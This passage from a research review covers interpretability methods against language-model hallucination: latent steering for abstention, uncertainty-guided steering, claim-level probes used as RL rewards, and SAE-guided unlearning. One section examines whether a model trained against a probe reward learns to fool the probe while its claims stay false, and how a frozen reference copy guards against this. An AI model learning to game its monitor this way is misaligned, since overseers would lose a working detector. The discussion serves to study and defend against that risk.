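| Dense steering | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2 |
| Dr. No, strength 5 | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7 |
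| Dr. No, strength 7 | 29.5% | 54.4% | 38.2 |

Dr. No has the highest harmonic mean, but random abstention that lost as many right answers would produce about 11 points of Dr. No's 17-point gain on unanswerable questions. The other 6 points require distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions. Hasanov and colleagues also tested six ways of rejecting low-confidence answers, and only one clearly beat random abstention.

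On this test, a logit bias, which adds a constant to one output score, works almost as well as Dr. No. The paper's main comparison uses a bias of 1, which does no better than chance, but an appendix shows that a bias of 2 gives almost the same two rates as Dr. No at strength 7. The choice of latents does matter to Dr. No, since steering with random ones gave a harmonic mean of only 35.6.

On a second benchmark, MM-UPD, each question has a solvable and an unsolvable version, and the model must answer the first and abstain on the second. Dr. No raised the average success rate from 38.4% to 44.4%. The prompt alone reached 46.8%, rejecting low-probability answers reached 48.1%, and Dr. No combined with the prompt reached 49.2%. In the paper's table, Dr. No beat the prompt on only one of the benchmark's three parts, where the question doesn't fit the image. The prompt did better when the right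 option was missing (37.7% against 30.2%) and when none of the options fitted the question (50.5% against 45.5%). The paper's text, however, says that Dr. No beats the prompt on all three parts.

The best results came from text. On three sets of maths problems, Dr. No raised the share of unanswerable problems on which Qwen3.5-2B abstained from 71.0% to 88.2%, while accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 71.3% to 69.2%. With equal numbers of each kind, the model would avoid about eight false answers for each right answer it lost. With the best confidence-based method, it abstained on 84.9% of the unanswerable problems and got 68.9% of the answerable ones right. Hasanov and colleagues don't report results for a logit bias or dense steering on these problems, so it is unclear whether the simpler methods would again have come close. On MuSiQue, where the model has to combine several documents,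 Dr. No lowered the harmonic mean from 61.1 to 59.9.

The method is cheap to run. It increased response time by 1% and memory use by half a gibibyte.

### A large effect in the wrong direction

Counting only abstentions can make a harmful edit look like a success. Vicentino, who found no benefit from steering with a single entity latent in Qwen3.6-27B, also ablated 200 latents at once. This had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than ablating 200 random latents did, which would normally be good evidence that the latents matter. But when Claude graded the answers, it found that the ablation had eliminated the model's few correct answers about known entities and made wrong answers more common.

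The share of responses that were neither right nor wrong fell from 30% to 23%, so the model was answering more often but never correctly. Its starting accuracy of 8% is oddly low for entities it is supposed to know, so something about the questions or the grading probably made the task unusually hard. Comparison with random latents shows that an effect is specific to the chosen latents, but the answers have to be graded to show whether the effect is an improvement.

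The latent was also no better at detection than simpler tools. Its AUROC was 0.814, compared with 0.859 for a difference of averages and 0.887 for an ordinary probe, though these differences were within statistical error.

*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports a similar failure with 300 SAE features in a test of calibration. Ablating any single feature had a negligible effect. Steering with the 128 features that had individually looked most helpful lowered accuracy by 0.12 percentage points and increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 0.14 points.

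### Steering towards a better answer

Instead of making a model abstain, one can try to push it towards the right answer. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, do this at every token while the model reasons. Their method, USteer, takes the state z at a late layer, finds the token that the model would write if it stopped there, and measures how closely z points towards that token's vector w in the output matrix:

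confidence = (w·z)² / ‖z‖²

It then moves the state a small step in the direction that increases this score most. The direction differs for each token, and the method needs no labelled examples. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the model always writes its most likely token.

| Model | CommonsenseQA (1,221 questions) | StrategyQA (229) | GSM8K (1,319) | AQuA (254) |
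|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | +3.1 | +4.8 | +2.1 | +1.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | +1.5 | +2.2 | +1.1 | +0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +0.8 | +3.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.5 | 0.0 |

None of the changes in accuracy are negative, but many of the gains are tiny. The largest model's 0.4-point gain on StrategyQA amounts to one question. For the two smallest models, the 95% intervals around each accuracy are about 2 to 3 points either way on the larger datasets and about 6 on the smaller ones, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't claim statistical significance here. When the smallest model sampled its answers to CommonsenseQA at random, the gains over five runs were 2.0 to 3.3 points, and the intervals mostly didn't overlap. However, those intervals account for the randomness of sampling but not for the choice of questions.

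Tuning may also have inflated the results. The researchers chose the steering strength for each dataset using validation questions, and three of the four test sets are themselves validation or development sets, so some questions may have been used for both tuning and testing.

Patel and colleagues greatly reduced Llama's entropy while correcting few errors, but the method of Liu and colleagues made models both more confident and more accurate. Its gains came mostly from questions on which the model was unsure. Across the four datasets, Llama 3.2 1B gained 6.7 points on the least confident quarter of questions, which leaves an average gain of about 1.2 points on the rest. Liu and colleagues note that the method may reinforce errors the model already makes confidently. The method also made repeated samples agree more often, which could make the remaining errors harder to catch by comparing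 samples.

USteer slows generation only slightly, adding 2% to the time per token in the smallest model and 6% in Qwen2.5 3B. But the model never abstains in these tests, and arithmetic mistakes count as hallucinations along with invented facts. It is therefore hard to tell from the results whether the method would help with a question like the one about Michael Batkin's sport, where the model has no right answer to find.

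Steering can't supply a fact that the model never learned. *HACK* (2025) separates hallucinations caused by missing knowledge from those that occur even though the model has the relevant knowledge. Steering reduced only the second kind. The researchers steered the attention heads because steering the residual stream did too much damage, but the model still lost up to 7% of its correct answers.

Some facts also become harder for a model to recall after further training. Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas (*MoRFI*, 2026) trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on question sets in which between 0% and 100% of the facts were new to the model. The more new facts a set contained, the more wrong answers the model gave to other questions, and longer training made this worse. They looked for SAE latents whose activation rose or fell steadily as the share of new facts increased.

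Steering just one of these latents recovered part of the lost accuracy in models trained only on new facts. A model trained only on familiar facts could also recall between 72% and 87% of the recovered facts. This suggests that the facts were still stored and that training had blocked access to them. However, the result concerns accuracy lost to one kind of training, in models that had not been trained to abstain, so it doesn't show how steering these latents would affect whether an ordinary assistant answers or declines.

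### Detecting false claims as a model writes them

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, most of them true, so withholding the whole answer would lose a lot of good information. It makes more sense to count right and wrong claims. In 2025, while working on real-time detection of invented entities in long answers, Oscar Obeso and colleagues built a set of about 20,000 prompts that call for detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used these prompts to build a detector for Gemma 3 12B, and then a training method that uses the detector.

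The detector consists of two probes. The first predicts at each token whether it belongs to the same claim as the token before, which marks out names, dates, numbers and citations. The second uses the activations across a whole claim to estimate the probability that the claim is false. To get labels, Prasad and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers and check each one twice with a web search. Gemini found support for 65.5% of them and judged 22.9% false. For the remaining 11.6%, it found too little information or its two checks disagreed. An average answer contained about 65 claims, about 15 of them false.

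The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out answers. That is higher than most scores for probes that use only the question, perhaps because this probe uses the claim and its context.

A more practical test used the two probes together while the model wrote. At a fixed threshold, 88% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 61% of all false claims. In an answer with 15 false claims, they would catch about 9, miss about 6, and wrongly flag only about one true claim. A reader therefore can't assume that unflagged claims are correct.

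### Rewarding corrections and retractions

In Prasad and colleagues' system, when the detector flags a claim, Gemma receives the claim in a separate context and chooses whether to maintain, correct or retract it. Gemma then writes a short passage to carry out that choice. A good retraction identifies the error and admits uncertainty, while a good correction must also state the right fact.

Two further probes grade these passages, one for retractions and one for corrections. Prasad and colleagues trained them to imitate Gemini's grades. They then trained Gemma by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with a high reward more likely, for 360 steps. The reward is

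reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

where the original Gemma judges the first two factors. Because the factors multiply, a passage that satisfies the probe but is unreadable or off the topic earns little. An added constraint kept corrections and retractions at a ratio of about 60 to 40, since retracting is easier and the model might otherwise have learned to do little else.

In use, the system samples 32 candidate passages for each flagged claim, takes a majority vote on whether to correct or retract the claim, and keeps the passage with the highest probe score. It can insert this passage into the answer, and Gemma then continues from there. The full system reduced false claims by 58%.

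| Source of the reduction | Share of the original false claims |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims without any help | 10% |
| Seeing a correction in the text makes the rest of the answer more accurate | 35% |
| Corrections and retractions resolve claims, minus new errors | 13% |

Training alone accounts for a fairly small part of the headline figure. Deploying only the trained weights should give a reduction of about 10%. When the passages were not inserted into the answer, the reduction was 31%. The untrained Gemma, with the same detector and with the passages inserted, achieved about the same reduction.

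The system also leaves many errors in place. It corrected or retracted only about a third of the false claims that the trained model still wrote. The detector caught 56% of these claims. Of the ones it caught, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36%, and handled the other 42% badly.

A model could reach such figures by making fewer claims, as in method A, and Prasad and colleagues checked for this. Without inserted passages, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so making fewer claims doesn't explain the 10% reduction. With inserted passages, the number fell to 59.1. If an answer starts with 15 false claims, a 58% reduction removes nearly 9 of them. The count doesn't show how many of the 4 or 5 missing claims were false. They could account for about half of that reduction if all of them were false, and for much less if they were a typical mixture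 of true and false claims.

Other side effects were small. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%, and scores on nine other benchmarks changed by no more than a point. In 1,000 blind comparisons judged by Gemini, the trained model's answer was chosen 50.9% of the time. But the researchers report that the text occasionally degenerated after repeated or severe insertions.

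The probes also made training much cheaper. Computing rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini grade everything with web searches. The first figure leaves out the millions of Gemini labels needed to build the probes, so the saving on a single training run is smaller than it looks. The probes can also provide information that doesn't appear in the model's output. Choosing among 256 candidate passages using Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10 was nearly 15 percentage points less effective than choosing with the probes.

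The same Gemini pipeline produced the training labels and graded the final results. If Gemini marks some kind of false claim as true, the probes learn to do the same, and the evaluation won't detect the error. Prasad and colleagues audited samples by hand, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

### Does training against a probe spoil it?

A probe is useful as a monitor only while its readings still indicate what they did when researchers built it. If a model is rewarded for a good probe reading, training might teach it to produce activations that the probe classifies as truthful while its claims stay false. Developers would then lose the probe as a detector without making the model more accurate.

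Prasad and colleagues guard against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the trained model's text. The trained model can therefore raise its reward only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own activations. It could still learn wording that the probes score too highly, such as a confident, plausible correction that is wrong.

There is some evidence that the model didn't only learn to fool the probes. Gemini's grades, which are separate from the probe scores, improved during training, and the share of successful corrections was still rising at the end. We would not expect these improvements if the model had only learned to fool the probes. The researchers also ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations to choose among 32 candidates, and the success rates were essentially the same as with the frozen copy.

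This is encouraging, but the second check used a single run, and 360 steps is a short training period. No reward depended on the detection probes, and Prasad and colleagues say that more optimisation might teach the model to evade the probes. The result supports reading the reward from a frozen copy, but it gives no assurance about training a model directly on its own activations.

### Training a model to abstain

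In *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) train the effect of steering into the model's weights for short answers. They sample ten answers to each question and call the question known if at least seven are right and unknown if at least seven are wrong. They then train part of the model to reproduce the steered activations, so that it admits ignorance on unknown questions. Yang and colleagues point out that, unlike earlier steering methods, theirs doesn't require monitoring and intervention every time the model runs.

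They report that hallucination fell by about 30% to 40% on several sets of short questions. This figure doesn't measure how many right answers the model lost, so the result could be close to that of either method A or method B. The training includes questions the model can answer, which should limit needless abstentions. But it leaves out questions the model gets right four to six times in ten, where the choice between answering and abstaining is hardest.

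### Making a known name read as unknown

The recognition latents can also serve the opposite purpose, making a model lose access to facts it has. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* does this for people whose details a developer has to remove, for instance after a legal request. For each layer, the method trains the weights to lower the loss

Σ max(zⱼ + c, 0) over "known" latents + Σ max(c − zⱼ, 0) over "unknown" latents

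where zⱼ is the latent's input at the last token of the person's name, before the threshold. The loss reaches zero when every "known" latent is at or below −c and every "unknown" latent is at or above c, so the training has a natural stopping point. Simply training a model to make the right answers less likely has no such point and can ruin the model.

The table gives the share of answers that contain the right fact, for 100 people the model should forget and for other subjects it should still know.

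| Model | Facts to forget | Same facts, under prompts designed to extract them | Facts to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% → 46.8% | 82.4% → 56.3% | 83.9% → 83.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.1% → 57.1% | 78.2% → 62.6% | 83.7% → 82.2% |

The method made the models forget more facts than any alternative tested, but they retained about half. Accuracy on TriviaQA also fell by about 3 points in both models, so the damage to other knowledge was slightly larger than the last column indicates. The result fits Ferrando and colleagues' idea that an "unknown" signal at a name interferes with recall, but training changes many weights at once, so the facts could have been lost for other reasons.

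Llama gives the right fact about 34 fewer times per hundred questions, but there is no measurement of how many of those answers became abstentions and how many became inventions, which is what matters most for hallucination. A model that no longer recognises an author might say so, or it might make up a biography, as Gemma did for Wilson Brown. Only saying so would be an improvement for a user. A privacy regulator might also object to a made-up biography, since false claims about a real person can do harm too.

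### The best-documented balance

For long answers, Prasad and colleagues' system has the best-documented gains and drawbacks. They measured the number of claims, general ability, answer quality and expense, and they separated the effect of training from that of the detector. But the 58% reduction comes from one 12-billion-parameter model, and most of it depends on running the detector and generating many candidate passages for each flagged claim. A developer who can accept the extra computation has good reason to try the system.

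For short answers, the evidence favours using a signal to choose where to intervene over steering the model in the same direction on every question. For example, Ji and colleagues' gated steering cut confident errors by about 30%, with a modest loss of right answers. But once a detector has flagged a short answer, a developer could replace it with "I don't know" without any steering. Nguyen and colleagues' classifier works in roughly this way, and it reduced both unsupported answers and needless abstentions. To justify the added risk of disturbing the model, steering would have to leave fewer errors than this replacement does, at the same number of right answers.
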